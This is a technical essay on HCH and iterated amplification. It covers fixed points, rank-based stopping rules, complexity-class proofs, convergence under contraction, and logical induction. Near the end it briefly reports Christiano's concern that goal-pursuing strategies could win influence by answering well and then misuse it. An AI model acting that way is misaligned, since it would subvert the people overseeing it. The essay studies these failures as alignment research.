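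A more serious problem for HCH is that any rival solution, however absurd, can remove an answer from the optimal fixed point by contradicting it. If some text would make Hugh copy it instead of multiplying, the factors of 8,633 are left blank again. Such a virus can therefore erase good answers even if nobody ever encounters it. The optimal fixed point is also not computable in general. A limit on file size keeps HCH's table of answers finite, but the table is still far too large to search.

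Philosophers have a parallel problem with sentences about their own truth. "This sentence is true" has the same form as the relay, and it can consistently be called either true or false. Saul Kripke's theory of truth allows many fixed points. *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood* (Fitting, 1994) explains that the sentence has no truth value in either the least fixed point or Kripke's counterpart of the optimal one. It isn't clear how much these two differ in practice. *Kripke's Intrinsic Truths in Boolean Systems* (Hsiung and Yuan, 2025) reports that researchers had found only scattered examples of sentences that have a truth value in the larger one but not in the least.

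Fitting explores a different rule, under which the sentence is false because nothing supports it except itself. Two sentences that each assert the other's truth, like Smith and Jones, are also false. He doesn't argue that the rule is correct, and notes that a preference for truth would work equally well mathematically. In HCH, the rule would make answers depend on wording. If Hugh merely relays the questions "Is Smith honest?" and "Is Smith a liar?", the answer to both is no.

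Another approach is to start with Hugh's unaided answers and add levels, as in the depth-n answers. This handles the relay well, because every level repeats what Hugh would say alone, and he knows that Paris is in France. It also keeps V out unless some Hugh comes up with it on his own. It does worse with Smith and Jones. Suppose Hugh has a hunch but no evidence about either man, and alone he would call each honest 60% of the time. If he then consults the machine three times and takes the majority, the figure rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8% over the next six levels. Had he started at 40%, he would have become just as sure that they were liars. In the version where he asks only once, the answers may never reach a fixed point. If he starts by thinking that Smith is honest and Jones is a liar, the two verdicts swap at every level.

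Simple repetition from an arbitrary function doesn't always reach a fixed point, so *The convergence of functions to fixedpoints of recursive definitions* (Manna and Shamir, 1977) gives a modified method that always converges to one "close" to the initial function. Every fixed point, including the bad ones, can be reached from some starting function, so the choice of starting function determines which one results. If HCH is supposed to extend Hugh's unaided judgment, that judgment is a natural place to start, but this would have to be added to the definition, since the fixed-point condition doesn't specify a starting point. Iterated amplification starts instead with a model that replies at random. If Hugh relays a question to that model, he trains it to keep giving the same random replies.

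## Stopping rules that force a single answer

Hugh needs a rule for choosing among fixed points only if his questions lead back to themselves or go on forever. If he avoids such questions, there is only one set of answers. In his comment on Christiano's HCH post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could stop at all. If it stops at some level, the Hugh at that level must be answering without the machine. Kennaway asked what lets this Hugh do something that the Hugh above him couldn't, whether he knows that he is at the bottom, and what all the other Hughs add if they just relay his answer.

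Vaniver replied, in effect, that the Hugh at the bottom has an easier question. Suppose the original question is whether some mathematical conjecture is true. The first Hugh can't prove it but sees how he could with three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each. The Hugh who gets lemma A finds that he needs three smaller lemmas. The Hugh who gets the first of those sees how to prove it and writes out the proof, which the Hugh above him uses. Vaniver added two precautions. Hugh could pass along the "stack trace", the list of questions that led to the current one, in case A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. He could also report failure to whoever asked him instead of inventing an answer.

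Kennaway then restated the idea as a rule that Hugh should never use the machine as a first resort. He should ask it only about questions that are "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense", and do the rest of the work himself.

### Why a rank leaves only one answer

The simplest way to make "smaller" precise is to give each question a whole number as its rank. When Hugh gets a question, he consults the machine only on questions of lower rank, so he answers questions of rank 0 without it. For example, the competence of one crew member could have rank 0, the competence of the crew rank 1, and the length of the flight rank 2.

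Suppose that two assignments, M and M′, are both fixed points. They agree on every question of rank 0, because Hugh's answer there doesn't depend on the machine. Now suppose they agree on every question of rank below r, and let Q have rank r. Hugh consults only on questions where M and M′ agree, so he gets the same replies with the same probabilities from either machine. His own answers to Q therefore have the same distribution:

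M(Q) = H^M(Q) = H^M′(Q) = M′(Q).

So M and M′ also agree at rank r, and by induction they agree at every rank.

Much the same argument shows that, for a question Q of rank r, HCH_n(Q) is the same for every n ≥ r. At rank 0, every depth gives Hugh's unaided answer. If r > 0 and n ≥ r, Hugh consults HCH_(n−1) on questions whose rank is at most r − 1, and so at most n − 1. By the induction hypothesis, adding levels wouldn't change those replies, so his answer to Q wouldn't change either. Once the depth-n answers stop changing, they match the fixed point. For ranked questions, this constructs the answer directly, without Brouwer's theorem.

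The proof doesn't require every question to have a rank. It works for flights even if Hugh's questions about ethics lead back to one another, as long as the questions about flights never lead to the ones about ethics. It also shows that the self-copying virus can't become the answer to a ranked question merely by being consistent with itself; some Hugh would have to write it without having read it first.

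Nobody needs to know the ranks in advance, as long as the questions are well-founded. Hugh has an hour, so he can consult the machine only a limited number of times. If message length is also limited, each question can lead to only finitely many others. By König's lemma, if the tree of questions below Q were infinite, it would contain an endless chain, because at least one of Q's finitely many branches would be infinite, the question at the top of that branch would also have an infinite branch, and so on down. So if there is no endless chain, the tree is finite, and the length of its longest chain can serve as the rank of Q.

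Each well-founded question then settles at some finite depth, but one depth may not be enough for all of them. A classic example from computing is the Ackermann function, which has these rules for whole numbers m and n:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)).

To apply the third rule, Hugh asks the machine for A(m, n − 1) and puts the reply into a second question. That question may contain a far larger number than the one he started with, but its first number is smaller. If the pairs are ordered by their first number, with ties broken by the second, every question Hugh asks comes earlier than the one he received, and no chain of questions can keep moving earlier forever. Kennaway had this kind of well-ordering in mind. The tree for A(4, 0) has 15 levels below the top, the tree for A(4, 1) has 65,535, and the number of levels in the tree for A(4, 2) has 19,729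 digits.

If questions must fit in a gigabyte, there are only finitely many, and a chain that never repeats a question can't be longer than the total number of questions. A single recursion depth is therefore enough for every well-founded question, but the only general bound on that depth is a number with 2.4 billion digits.

Kennaway still wasn't sure what anyone would gain. He wrote that if the machine only does work Hugh could have done, it gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, "but faster." This is roughly right for ranked questions, if the unaided Hugh has unlimited time and takes good notes. But HCH is supposed to describe what Hugh would conclude with far more time than he has. The tree that Vladimir Slepnev asked about would fit about three million years of thought into a day.

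### Counters, budgets and traces

So far, the rank has depended on Hugh's choice of questions. A designer who doesn't trust him to choose well can impose a rank by attaching to each question a resource that eventually runs out.

The simplest stopping rule is a counter. Hugh gets the question Q with n levels left, may consult only on questions with n − 1 levels left, and has to answer alone when the counter reaches zero. Every question now has exactly one answer, including the ones that caused trouble before. If Hugh relays his question to the machine and repeats its reply, the answer is whatever the Hugh at the bottom guesses. If he instead contradicts the machine's reply, and would say yes when answering alone, he says no with one level left, yes with two and no with three. A counter therefore gives one answer to "Q with n levels left", but doesn't show which n gives the answer to Q.

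A budget limits the total amount of work rather than the length of the longest chain. Ought considers an algorithm that may call on its human worker at most n times, and describes HCH as the limiting case where n is unbounded. Each question comes with a budget. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget it may use, and the reply includes the amount used. Since every call uses some of the budget, the remainder acts as a rank. In Ought's example, a worker has to multiply 351 by 5,019. She asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then asks for the sum of the two replies and 5,019. That takes four workers, including her. If the budget covered only three, she would have to do one of those steps herself.

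The two limits exclude different trees. Slepnev's tree fits a counter of nine but needs a budget of 1.1 billion. A budget of 1,000 allows a chain of 1,000 Hughs, or one Hugh with 999 direct assistants, but not a tree three levels deep with ten branches at each level, which needs 1,111. With a budget, Hugh must also decide how much of it to give each part of a question before he knows how hard that part is.

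No fixed budget is enough for every question. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks what it would take for a question-answering system to be at least as well informed as any given computation C. Because computations can be arbitrarily sophisticated, he lets the system grow with C. One of his candidates is max-HCH, whose budget depends on the complexity of C. The machine gives whichever answer Hugh would rate highest after consulting the machine. Ideally, the budget would grow slowly enough that a system able to match C could itself be matched by a slightly larger one.

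If subquestions took real time to answer, that would also impose a rank. Ought points out that everyone in the tree would have to finish before the first worker's time ran out, which would defeat the purpose of asking subquestions. The usual definition of HCH removes this limit by making the machine reply instantly, so something else has to stop the recursion.

Vaniver's stack trace is more selective, because it stops only chains that repeat themselves. Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether Smith is honest, and Smith and Jones vouch for each other. Hugh asks a second Hugh about Jones, and the trace includes the question about Smith. The second Hugh would normally ask about Smith, but he sees that this would complete a circle, so he reports that he can't tell. The first Hugh then says that he can't tell either, which seems right.

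But the trace becomes part of the question, so the answer about Jones may depend on who asked. The rule also excludes useful loops, such as the one that finds the factors of 8,633. And Hugh might not notice a circle if the wording changes each time, for example from "Is Smith honest?" to "Is Smith a man of his word?" A trace with thousands of entries would take him more than an hour to read. To avoid this, Ought suggests giving a worker a pointer to the whole tree, including the questions above her own, so that she can ask other workers to examine it.

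People who build recursive language models also have to choose these limits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes these systems as ones in which a model opens a separate context for a subproblem. There, a copy of the model either solves the subproblem or makes further calls, and only the answer goes back to the parent. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) notes that an influential 2025 design by Zhang and colleagues doesn't derive its stopping criterion from the structure of the recursion.

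*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports tests of such systems with one or two levels of recursion. One level raised the score of the model DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts. With two levels, the models began to "spawn endless sub-calls". On a simpler task, finding one item in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and the time per item rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. These figures come from single runs of 20 items, with models that are now about a year old. Still, the cap of two levels didn't prevent the runaway calls, because it limits the length of a chain but not the number of calls each copy makes. In HCH, Hugh's hour limits the number of calls as well.

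### Chess

Christiano's chess example shows how much the stopping rule matters. To find out whether White can force a win, Hugh asks the same question about the position after each legal move. He answers yes if at least one of the answers is yes on White's turn, or if all of them are yes on Black's. If every line of play ended in a checkmate or draw that Hugh could recognise, each position could be ranked by the largest number of moves that could still be played from it. Hugh's answers would be correct for finished games and therefore, by induction on rank, for every position. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano concludes that considered judgment "can be perfect" about such questions.

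However, pieces can move back and forth, so the same position can come up again. Suppose White and Black are shuffling their pieces through a cycle of four positions. If White does anything else, he loses his chance of winning, and if Black does anything else, White can checkmate him. On White's turn, the machine answers no for every other move, so Hugh says yes exactly when it answers yes for the next position in the cycle. On Black's turn, the machine answers yes for every other move, so Hugh again repeats its answer for the next position. The machine's answers are therefore consistent whether it says that White wins in all four positions or in none of them. The game is actually a draw, since neither player gains by leaving the cycle. Christiano warns that a cycle like this "could be incorrectly assigned any value".

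Starting from Hugh's unaided answers doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose that without help he says no to every question about a position unless he can see on the board that the answer is yes. He then says no at every depth when asked whether White can force a win, and also when asked whether Black can avoid losing. Both answers have settled, but they contradict each other, and only the first is right.

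Christiano says that making the recursion well-founded isn't hard, but doesn't explain how. One way is to add a move counter and ask, "Can White force checkmate within n moves?", counting each player's turn as one move. After each move, Hugh asks the same question with n − 1. When n reaches zero, he says yes if Black is already in checkmate and no otherwise. The rank is n, so there is only one consistent set of answers. In the shuffling example, the answer is no for every n. If he instead asks whether Black can avoid checkmate for n moves, the answer is yes for every n, which is correct.

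The counter works better here than it did for the contrarian because the Hugh with no moves left has a different question, which he can answer by looking at the board. A Hugh who has run out of levels and still has to answer the original question can only guess.

n has to be large enough to answer the original question. Under the current rules, a game is drawn automatically once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, and at most 30 pieces can be captured, so a game has at most 126 pawn moves and captures. These divide the game into at most 127 stretches of up to 150 moves each, counting both players' moves, for a total of at most 19,050. So if Hugh includes the count for this rule in his description of each position, "Can White force a win?" is the same question as "Can White force a win within 19,050 moves?",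 and its answer settles by depth 19,050. With a smaller n, he would wrongly say no whenever the quickest forced win takes more than n moves.

Chess programmers have avoided the problem in another way. They have built complete tables for endings with few pieces by working backwards from checkmate, labelling positions as won or lost, and counting any position left unlabelled as a draw. They can count the draws only once the labelling is complete, and no single Hugh could take that last step, because he sees only his own question and the replies to it.

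Christiano would prefer to catch errors through careful scrutiny, and he thinks cycles are one of the places where strange answers are more likely. If scrutiny isn't enough, he writes, "we would want to focus our attention on well-founded sets of queries". But Hugh then has to find a suitable rank. Chess provides one because the rules force games to end, but a question like how to get to the moon has no obvious equivalent.

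### One step of a computation at a time

However, any question a computer can answer has a suitable rank. In the same essay, Christiano describes how Hugh could find the result of a long computation C. Hugh carries out one step, which turns C into a slightly shorter computation C′, and asks the machine for the result of C′. The rank is the number of steps left. Hugh doesn't need to know this number, as long as it is finite.

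Hubinger turned this idea into a series of proofs in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumes that Hugh can solve any problem in P (those solvable in polynomial time), but nothing harder without the model Hugh is helping to train. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, Hugh has a strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer. For iterated amplification, the optimal models are the fixed points.

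This definition requires every optimal model to be right. If one were enough, Hugh could relay every question, and the proposal would access every class, because a model that answered everything correctly would be optimal under that strategy. But a model that answered everything incorrectly would also be optimal, and training would not favor the correct one. Hubinger rules out the wrong fixed points by induction on the number of steps left.

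His first proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. At each step, the rules determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Some states end the computation by accepting or rejecting the input.

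Given a problem p, Hugh asks about the machine's starting position. A question about any later position contains p, the state, the symbol under the head, and the tape contents on either side. The Hugh who receives it carries out one step. If the machine has stopped, he answers "accept" or "reject". Otherwise, he asks about the new position. When one step remains, he gives the right answer himself. If every model at a fixed point is right when i steps remain, Hugh gets a correct reply when i + 1 steps remain, so the model must also be right at i + 1.

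Each Hugh copies out the whole tape, so the tape has to be short enough for him to read. This strategy therefore covers PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The computation can still be very long. A tape of 100 cells with two possible symbols can hold more than 10^30 patterns, and the machine may go through all of them.

### From PSPACE to EXP

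A computation that takes exponentially many steps may also fill exponentially many cells, and then Hugh can't copy the tape. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that Hugh can instead ask whether a single cell x holds the symbol y at time t. Hubinger was already working on a similar proof and published it soon afterwards.

In Hubinger's version, p:i is the question of what state the machine is in and which symbol is under its head after i steps. The question p:i:j is which symbol is j cells away from the head then. To answer p:i, Hugh asks for the state and symbol after i − 1 steps, and for the symbols on either side. From these he works out what the machine does next and which symbol ends up under the head. To answer p:i:j, he finds out which way the head moved in the last step and works out where the cell was relative to the head before that move. If the cell was under the head, he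 knows what the machine wrote there. Otherwise its symbol hasn't changed, so he asks for the symbol in that place after i − 1 steps. When i is zero, he can answer directly from the starting position.

Every question about step i leads only to questions about step i − 1, so i acts as the rank. Even a very large i is short enough to write down, since 2^100 has only 31 digits. To solve the original problem, Hugh calculates an upper bound on the number of steps the machine can take before stopping and asks for its state at that step. Weak HCH can therefore access EXP.

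The strategy is extremely wasteful if separate copies of Hugh do all the work. For a computation of 1,000 steps, there are only about a million different questions, but the tree contains more than 2^1,000 Hughs, most of whom repeat each other's work. Vaniver noticed the same problem in his example, where different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. The repetition doesn't affect the definition of HCH, in which the answer to each question appears once in the assignment, however many Hughs ask for it.

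Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a cleverer strategy might solve harder problems. But weak HCH can't go beyond EXP if questions are ranked and Hugh's answers involve no chance. There are only exponentially many questions short enough for him to ask, so a computer could fill in the whole table of answers in exponential time, starting with the lowest ranks.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. If a model's context (the amount of text it can read at once) has polynomial length, the model can solve only problems in P without recursion, but can solve problems in EXP with it. A recursive model with a fixed cap on depth can do no more than a model that manages a single context well, for example by summarising earlier work. With a polynomial context, this limits it to problems in PSPACE.

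A fixed cap would restrict Hubinger's Hugh even more than the language models, because he has to stop after polynomial time, while they can keep working for much longer than their context. If he consults the machine at most n² times on a question of length n, and the questions don't get longer, ten levels contain roughly n^20 Hughs. That is still polynomial, so the whole tree can only solve problems in P. In Hubinger's proof, the counter starts at a number that grows exponentially with the length of the question, and the proof wouldn't work with a constant.

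### Pointers and strong HCH

Weak HCH has trouble when the numbers or the tape become too long for Hugh to read. Strong HCH removes this limit by letting him pass pointers. In Hubinger's proof, one pointer leads to the tape on the left of the head and another to the tape on the right. To move the head left, Hugh opens the left pointer, which gives him the nearest symbol and a new pointer to everything beyond it. He then adds the symbol he has just written to the front of the tape on the right. He handles only a few symbols and pointers at each step, however long the tape becomes.

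The first proof then works without any limit on memory. The rank is still the number of steps left, so strong HCH accesses R, the class of all decidable problems. Ought's taxonomy makes the same point informally, noting that a group of workers can perform any computation if each carries out one step of a Turing machine and the tape is a linked list.

It is less clear what these results imply for real people. One commenter on Hubinger's post observed that he could solve small instances of some very hard problems but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the question, but a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. The same commenter found the proofs less convincing than the corresponding one for debate, because nobody expects people to use iterated amplification by simulating Turing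 machines. Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory. Another objection is that real models won't reach the optimum the proofs assume.

The main limitation of Hubinger's proofs in showing that HCH has a single answer is that Hugh needs a program to simulate. If he has one that solves his problem, the number of steps it has left serves as the rank. Nobody has a program that works out the right economic policy, so Hugh has to split that question up by judgment, and the proofs don't guarantee that his subquestions will have ranks.

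### Programs that never halt

The proof for strong HCH covers only computations that finish. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³. He arranges all the triples in a list and checks the first. If it works, he says yes. If not, he asks the machine whether there is a solution further down the list and repeats its reply. Euler showed that there are no solutions, so the search never ends.

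Every Hugh therefore relays the next one's reply, and any probability of yes is consistent as long as it is the same for every Hugh. The machine can even answer yes every time. Each Hugh finds that his own triple fails, hears that a solution lies further on, and passes that answer back. His answer is consistent with what he heard, even though no Hugh ever sees a solution. The induction can't exclude this because it starts from the last step of the computation, and this computation has no last step.

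It would help if Hugh could identify such questions in advance and refuse to answer them, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, halting if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if it is "halts". The second program acts like the contrarian, but a coin flip can't resolve the contradiction here because the prediction has to be definite.

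The same result applies to the depth-n answers. Suppose Hugh simulates a program one step at a time, and when he has no more levels below him, he reports how many steps have run. If the program halts, the depth-n answer eventually becomes "it halts" and stays that way. If it doesn't, the answer is "still running after n steps", which changes at every depth. A general method for deciding which answers settle would therefore also decide which programs halt, so no such method exists.

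This conclusion depends on questions having unlimited size. If questions are limited to a gigabyte, there are finitely many of them. If Hugh is also a known algorithm with a time limit, a computer could in principle trace every chain and check whether it ends or repeats, but this would take far too long to do before asking Hugh a question.

An endless chain of questions can still have a single answer. Suppose Hugh asks the machine for a solution to x³ + y³ = z³ instead of a yes or no. If the machine gives him three numbers, he checks them, leaving any long arithmetic to ranked subquestions, and gives them as his own answer only if they work. Otherwise he answers "none". No triple can pass the check, so "none" is the only answer in any fixed point, even though the questions go on forever.

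He can do the same with any program by asking at which step it halts, then simulating it for that many steps to check the answer. If the program halts, the chain of questions ends and he gets the right number. If it never halts, every number fails the check and he says "never". So with unlimited message sizes, strong HCH has a single, correct answer to whether any given program halts. No model that runs on a computer can give all of those answers, by Turing's theorem.

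## Whether answers settle as levels are added

When a question has no rank, you can't tell from the number of fixed points how the depth-n answers will behave. The contrarian has exactly one fixed point, a coin flip, but his depth-n answers alternate between yes and no forever, so adding levels never gets Hugh to the one consistent answer. For the relay, every probability is a fixed point, and the answers still settle immediately on whatever Hugh would say alone.

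Some answers also approach a limit without ever settling. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a bridge is safe. One time in five, he does the calculation himself and finds that it is safe. The rest of the time, he asks the machine the same question and repeats its reply. If he has no machine, he says no to be safe. The probability that he wrongly says no is 1 at depth 0, 0.8 at depth 1, 0.64 at depth 2 and 0.8^n at depth n. It converges to zero but is positive at every finite depth.

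The difference matters less if only the most likely answer counts. From depth 4 onward, Hugh is more likely to say yes than no, so his most likely answer has settled even though the probabilities are still changing. The same happens whenever the probabilities converge to a limit in which one answer is clearly the most likely.

Answers can converge without settling only if Hugh does some things at random or messages have no maximum size. Otherwise, there are only finitely many possible tables of answers, and each level's table determines the next, so a table must eventually recur and the levels repeat from then on. Either the table stays the same, which means every answer has settled, or the levels cycle through several tables. But the repetition may start only after more levels than anyone could count.

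In a comment on Paul Christiano's HCH post, Rafael Harth defined HCH^P, the buildable version, as the limit of a series of trained predictors, each built on the one before. Harth noted that nobody could reach this limit, because each of the infinitely many predictors needs its own training run. A more basic problem is that the series has no limit for a Hugh like the contrarian.

### A condition that guarantees convergence

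A theorem Stefan Banach proved in 1922 gives a condition for avoiding these problems. The map must bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor, which is a stronger requirement than the continuity Brouwer's theorem needs. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map from any start leads towards that point. This application doesn't seem to appear in the HCH literature, but it takes only a few lines to derive.

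The distance between two machines is the largest difference, over all questions and all sets of answers, between the probabilities they give. It is 0 if the machines are identical and can't be more than 1. Suppose there is a number c, less than 1, such that whenever two machines are at most d apart, Hugh's answers with one machine are at most c × d away from his answers with the other.

If M and M′ are both fixed points, Hugh reproduces each of them exactly, so

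distance(M, M′) = distance(H^M, H^M′) ≤ c × distance(M, M′).

With c below 1, this is possible only if the distance is zero, so there is just one fixed point. Hugh's unaided answers are at most 1 away from it, and each level multiplies the distance by c or less, so the error at depth n is at most c^n. The error is below 1% after 21 levels if c = 0.8, after 44 if c = 0.9, and after 459 if c = 0.99. The bridge example has c = 0.8 and an error of exactly 0.8^n, so the bound can't be improved in general.

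The argument works even without a limit on the size of answers. When Hugh had to name a whole number and always added one to the machine's reply, there was no fixed point. His c is 1, because adding one to every answer leaves two machines as far apart as before. If he instead says 0 one time in ten without asking the machine, c falls to 0.9 and there is exactly one consistent distribution. It gives 0 a probability of 10%, 1 a probability of 9%, 2 a probability of 8.1%, and so on.

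Training adds errors of its own. Suppose that a model is within E of the fixed point. A person who consults it gives answers within cE, and if the next round of training introduces a further error of at most e, the new model is within cE + e. Over many rounds the initial error dies away, and the errors from training add up to at most

e + ce + c²e + … = e/(1 − c).

With c = 0.8 and e = 0.01, the total stays within 0.05 however many rounds there are. If c is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and small errors can accumulate until the answers are useless.

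The condition also gives a way to judge a finished model. If Hugh reproduces the model's answers to within δ when he consults it, the model is within δ/(1 − c) of the fixed point. This bound explains how the misleading predictor could be wrong about Hugh only once in a thousand questions and still give the opposite of the only consistent answer. In that example, Hugh repeated what he heard 999 times in 1,000, so c was 0.999 and the bound was 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1, the largest possible error.

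These bounds apply only if the errors are small on every question that Hugh might ask, and not just on average.

When the answers oscillate, smaller steps can help. Suppose each new machine is an equal mixture of the old one and Hugh's answers with its help. The fixed points stay the same, but the contrarian now reaches his coin flip in one step. An equal mixture isn't enough for the Hugh who asks a question 101 times and contradicts the majority. He reacts so sharply that the probability of yes usually ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds. If each new machine instead takes only a fifth of its answers from him and the rest from the old one, the combined map has a c of about 0.81, and the oscillation dies out. A gradual training process might therefore converge even when adding whole levels would not.

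### What the condition costs

Amplification is useful because Hugh relies on the answers he gets, and the condition limits how much he can rely on them. He could keep c at 0.8 by consulting the machine four times in five and asking it one question each time. The full tree would contain one Hugh at the top, an average of 0.8 at the next level, 0.64 at the one after, and so on. That adds up to an average of only five Hughs, and at an hour each, their five hours of thought are hardly enough for an enlightened judgment.

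Alternatively, Hugh could ask many questions and give each reply little weight. If he asks ten questions, and changing one reply never shifts the probabilities of his own answer by more than eight percentage points, then c is at most 0.8. The tree can now be enormous, but whatever the copies 40 levels down discover can shift the probabilities of the top answer by at most 0.8^40, or about one part in 7,500. In chess, Hugh could then make almost no use of a checkmate 40 moves away.

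Christiano's HCH post describes a similar trade-off: "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system". A guarded person's system is more likely to reflect their interests, and Christiano leaves open whether a prudent person could have a system that is also capable. Guardedness in his sense is broader than a low c because it includes suspicion of manipulative answers, but both reduce the influence a reply can have.

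The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. For questions with ranks, the answers settle however much Hugh relies on the machine. To estimate the length of a flight, he might need replies about the weather, the crew and the congestion, and any wrong reply would make his estimate wrong. His c is then close to 3, yet the answer settles at depth 2. A high c still matters here if the machine is imperfect. If training adds a 1% error at every rank and each Hugh relies on three replies in this way, the error could be 1% at rank 0, 4% at rank 1 and 13% at rank 2.

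Asking the same question several times can ease the tension. Suppose Hugh's answer depends entirely on one yes-or-no reply, so he asks for it three times and takes the majority. If the machine is wrong with probability x, he is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. When x is below 10%, this formula shrinks the gap between any two error rates to at most 0.54 times its original size. So Hugh can rely on the machine completely and still have a contraction, but only among machines that are already at least 90% accurate. If the machine is wrong more than half the time, majority votes reinforce its errors, as they could with Smith and Jones.

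### Being right without knowing it

If nobody knows a suitable c or rank, adding levels may still lead to the right answer in a weaker sense, which two papers describe. In *Limiting recursion*, E. Mark Gold (1965) considers an algorithm that produces an endless series of guesses. It solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, Hilary Putnam (1965) allows a decision procedure to change its answer any finite number of times, and doesn't require a way to tell whether the current answer is final. Someone who always believes the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and end up right, though even then, Putnam writes, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

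Hugh can solve the halting problem in this sense. He simulates a program one step per level and guesses that it never halts if he runs out of levels. If the program runs forever, he is right at every depth, and if it halts, he is wrong only until there are enough levels for the simulation to reach the halt. His answer therefore changes at most once as levels are added, and it settles on the truth. But Turing's result implies that no program can always compute in advance how many levels are enough.

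For the same reason, a long run of unchanged answers doesn't by itself prove that the answer has settled. One Turing machine with two symbols and five states runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape and then halts. Hugh would give the same wrong answer about it at more than 47 million depths in a row. Some six-state machines halt only after a number of steps that has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Waiting longer for more complicated programs wouldn't solve the problem, because a computable rule that always waited long enough could be used to decide which programs halt, and no algorithm can do that.

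An unchanged answer is better evidence when we know something else about how one level relates to the next. If Hugh never acts at random and two successive levels agree on every question, all later levels must agree with them too. Agreement on one question isn't enough, because the replies it depends on may still be changing further down. Knowing c also helps. If c = 0.8 and no answer's distribution moves by more than 1% from one level to the next, the later level is within 4% of the limit. A good record on similar questions is also evidence, though it is inductive and not proof.

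The same uncertainty affects reflective oracles, on which Demski based his model of HCH. Wyeth and colleagues show that later stages of their search will move a guess made at stage k by less than 1/2^k in total, provided the search never replaces that guess. The bound therefore doesn't give a steadily shrinking margin of error for all guesses.

Limit computability also restricts what these oracles can do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no single program can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, then running it with a limit-computable oracle would make it possible to tell when the guesses about a reply had come close enough to their limit, and so to compute the reply in finite time. A program could then compute the oracle's reply about that same program and return the opposite, which is a contradiction. This restriction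 doesn't apply to strong HCH because its machine can reply with a whole number of any size, whereas a reflective oracle's outputs come from a finite list.

### Logical induction

Demski compares HCH with a kind of reasoning that never finishes but has some assurance of improving. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slower process produces proofs. Each probability is also a price at which computer programs, called traders, can bet on the statement. If the probability is 40%, they can buy or sell, for 40 cents, a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

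This requirement forces the probabilities to converge. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 and make an unlimited profit. HCH's definition includes no such trader or other penalty for swinging, so the contrarian's answers can alternate for ever.

A logical inductor can handle even statements that resemble the contrarian. For each day n, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a statement that is true exactly when its own probability on day n is below 50%. As the days pass, these probabilities converge to 50%, or to 80% if that is the threshold. The algorithm uses Brouwer's theorem to find each day's probabilities, solving for an approximate fixed point directly instead of reacting to its previous answer.

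However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement and every level of confidence short of certainty (such as 99%), a day by which the statement's probability will have passed that level. If such a rule existed, an algorithm could take any statement and run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a level that the probability hasn't passed by the day the rule gives. Exactly one search would succeed, because the probability of an unprovable statement stays below some fixed level less than 1. The algorithm would therefore determine whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do.

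A logical inductor has a form of trust in its later beliefs. Conditional on its one day giving a statement a probability above 95%, it already gives that statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current probability for the statement is low. The theorem makes an allowance for paradoxical statements, and it holds only in the long run, over an infinite series of statements, so it does not guarantee the result for any particular one.

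Demski points out that HCH has no such theorem and no notion of successive improvement once it reaches its fixed point, because a Hugh who consults HCH is just HCH again. The definition also takes Hugh as he is at one moment, so he never learns better ways of answering questions. Demski therefore calls HCH a "freeze-frame" of the process that logical induction describes. He combines the two in bounded oracle induction. Each day, its market is at a fixed point of self-consultation, and it improves from day to day by giving more weight to strategies that have answered well.

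HCH has the advantage of needing only Hugh's answers. Demski didn't know how to define a real person's improved judgment by logical induction, which would require much more information about how their beliefs work. He hoped that some assumption about people might supply the missing trust. One candidate was that a person who keeps deliberating will eventually notice and correct any inconsistency that an efficient trader could exploit. Nobody in the discussion proved that this would be enough.

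Christiano replied in the comments that HCH is about deliberation, while logical induction is about trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, he wrote, but it optimises for its own criterion, which may not be what anybody wants. He also expected "consequentialists", strategies that pursue their own goals, to take it over. Such a strategy could gain influence by answering well and then misuse it. The long-run guarantees of logical induction allow a limited number of such failures, and even one may be too many if the question is important. In deliberation, the original person indirectly determines what the process aims for, and a strong enough deliberator may be able to suppress such takeovers. The drawback of deliberation, he wrote, is "who knows if it works".

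Demski agreed that the algorithm would be an unhelpful design for a real system, but he defended the criterion as a theory of good deliberation, since it sets a standard for changing one's mind over time. He also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between deliberation and trial and error. A person who weighs several hypotheses against the evidence seems to be doing both.

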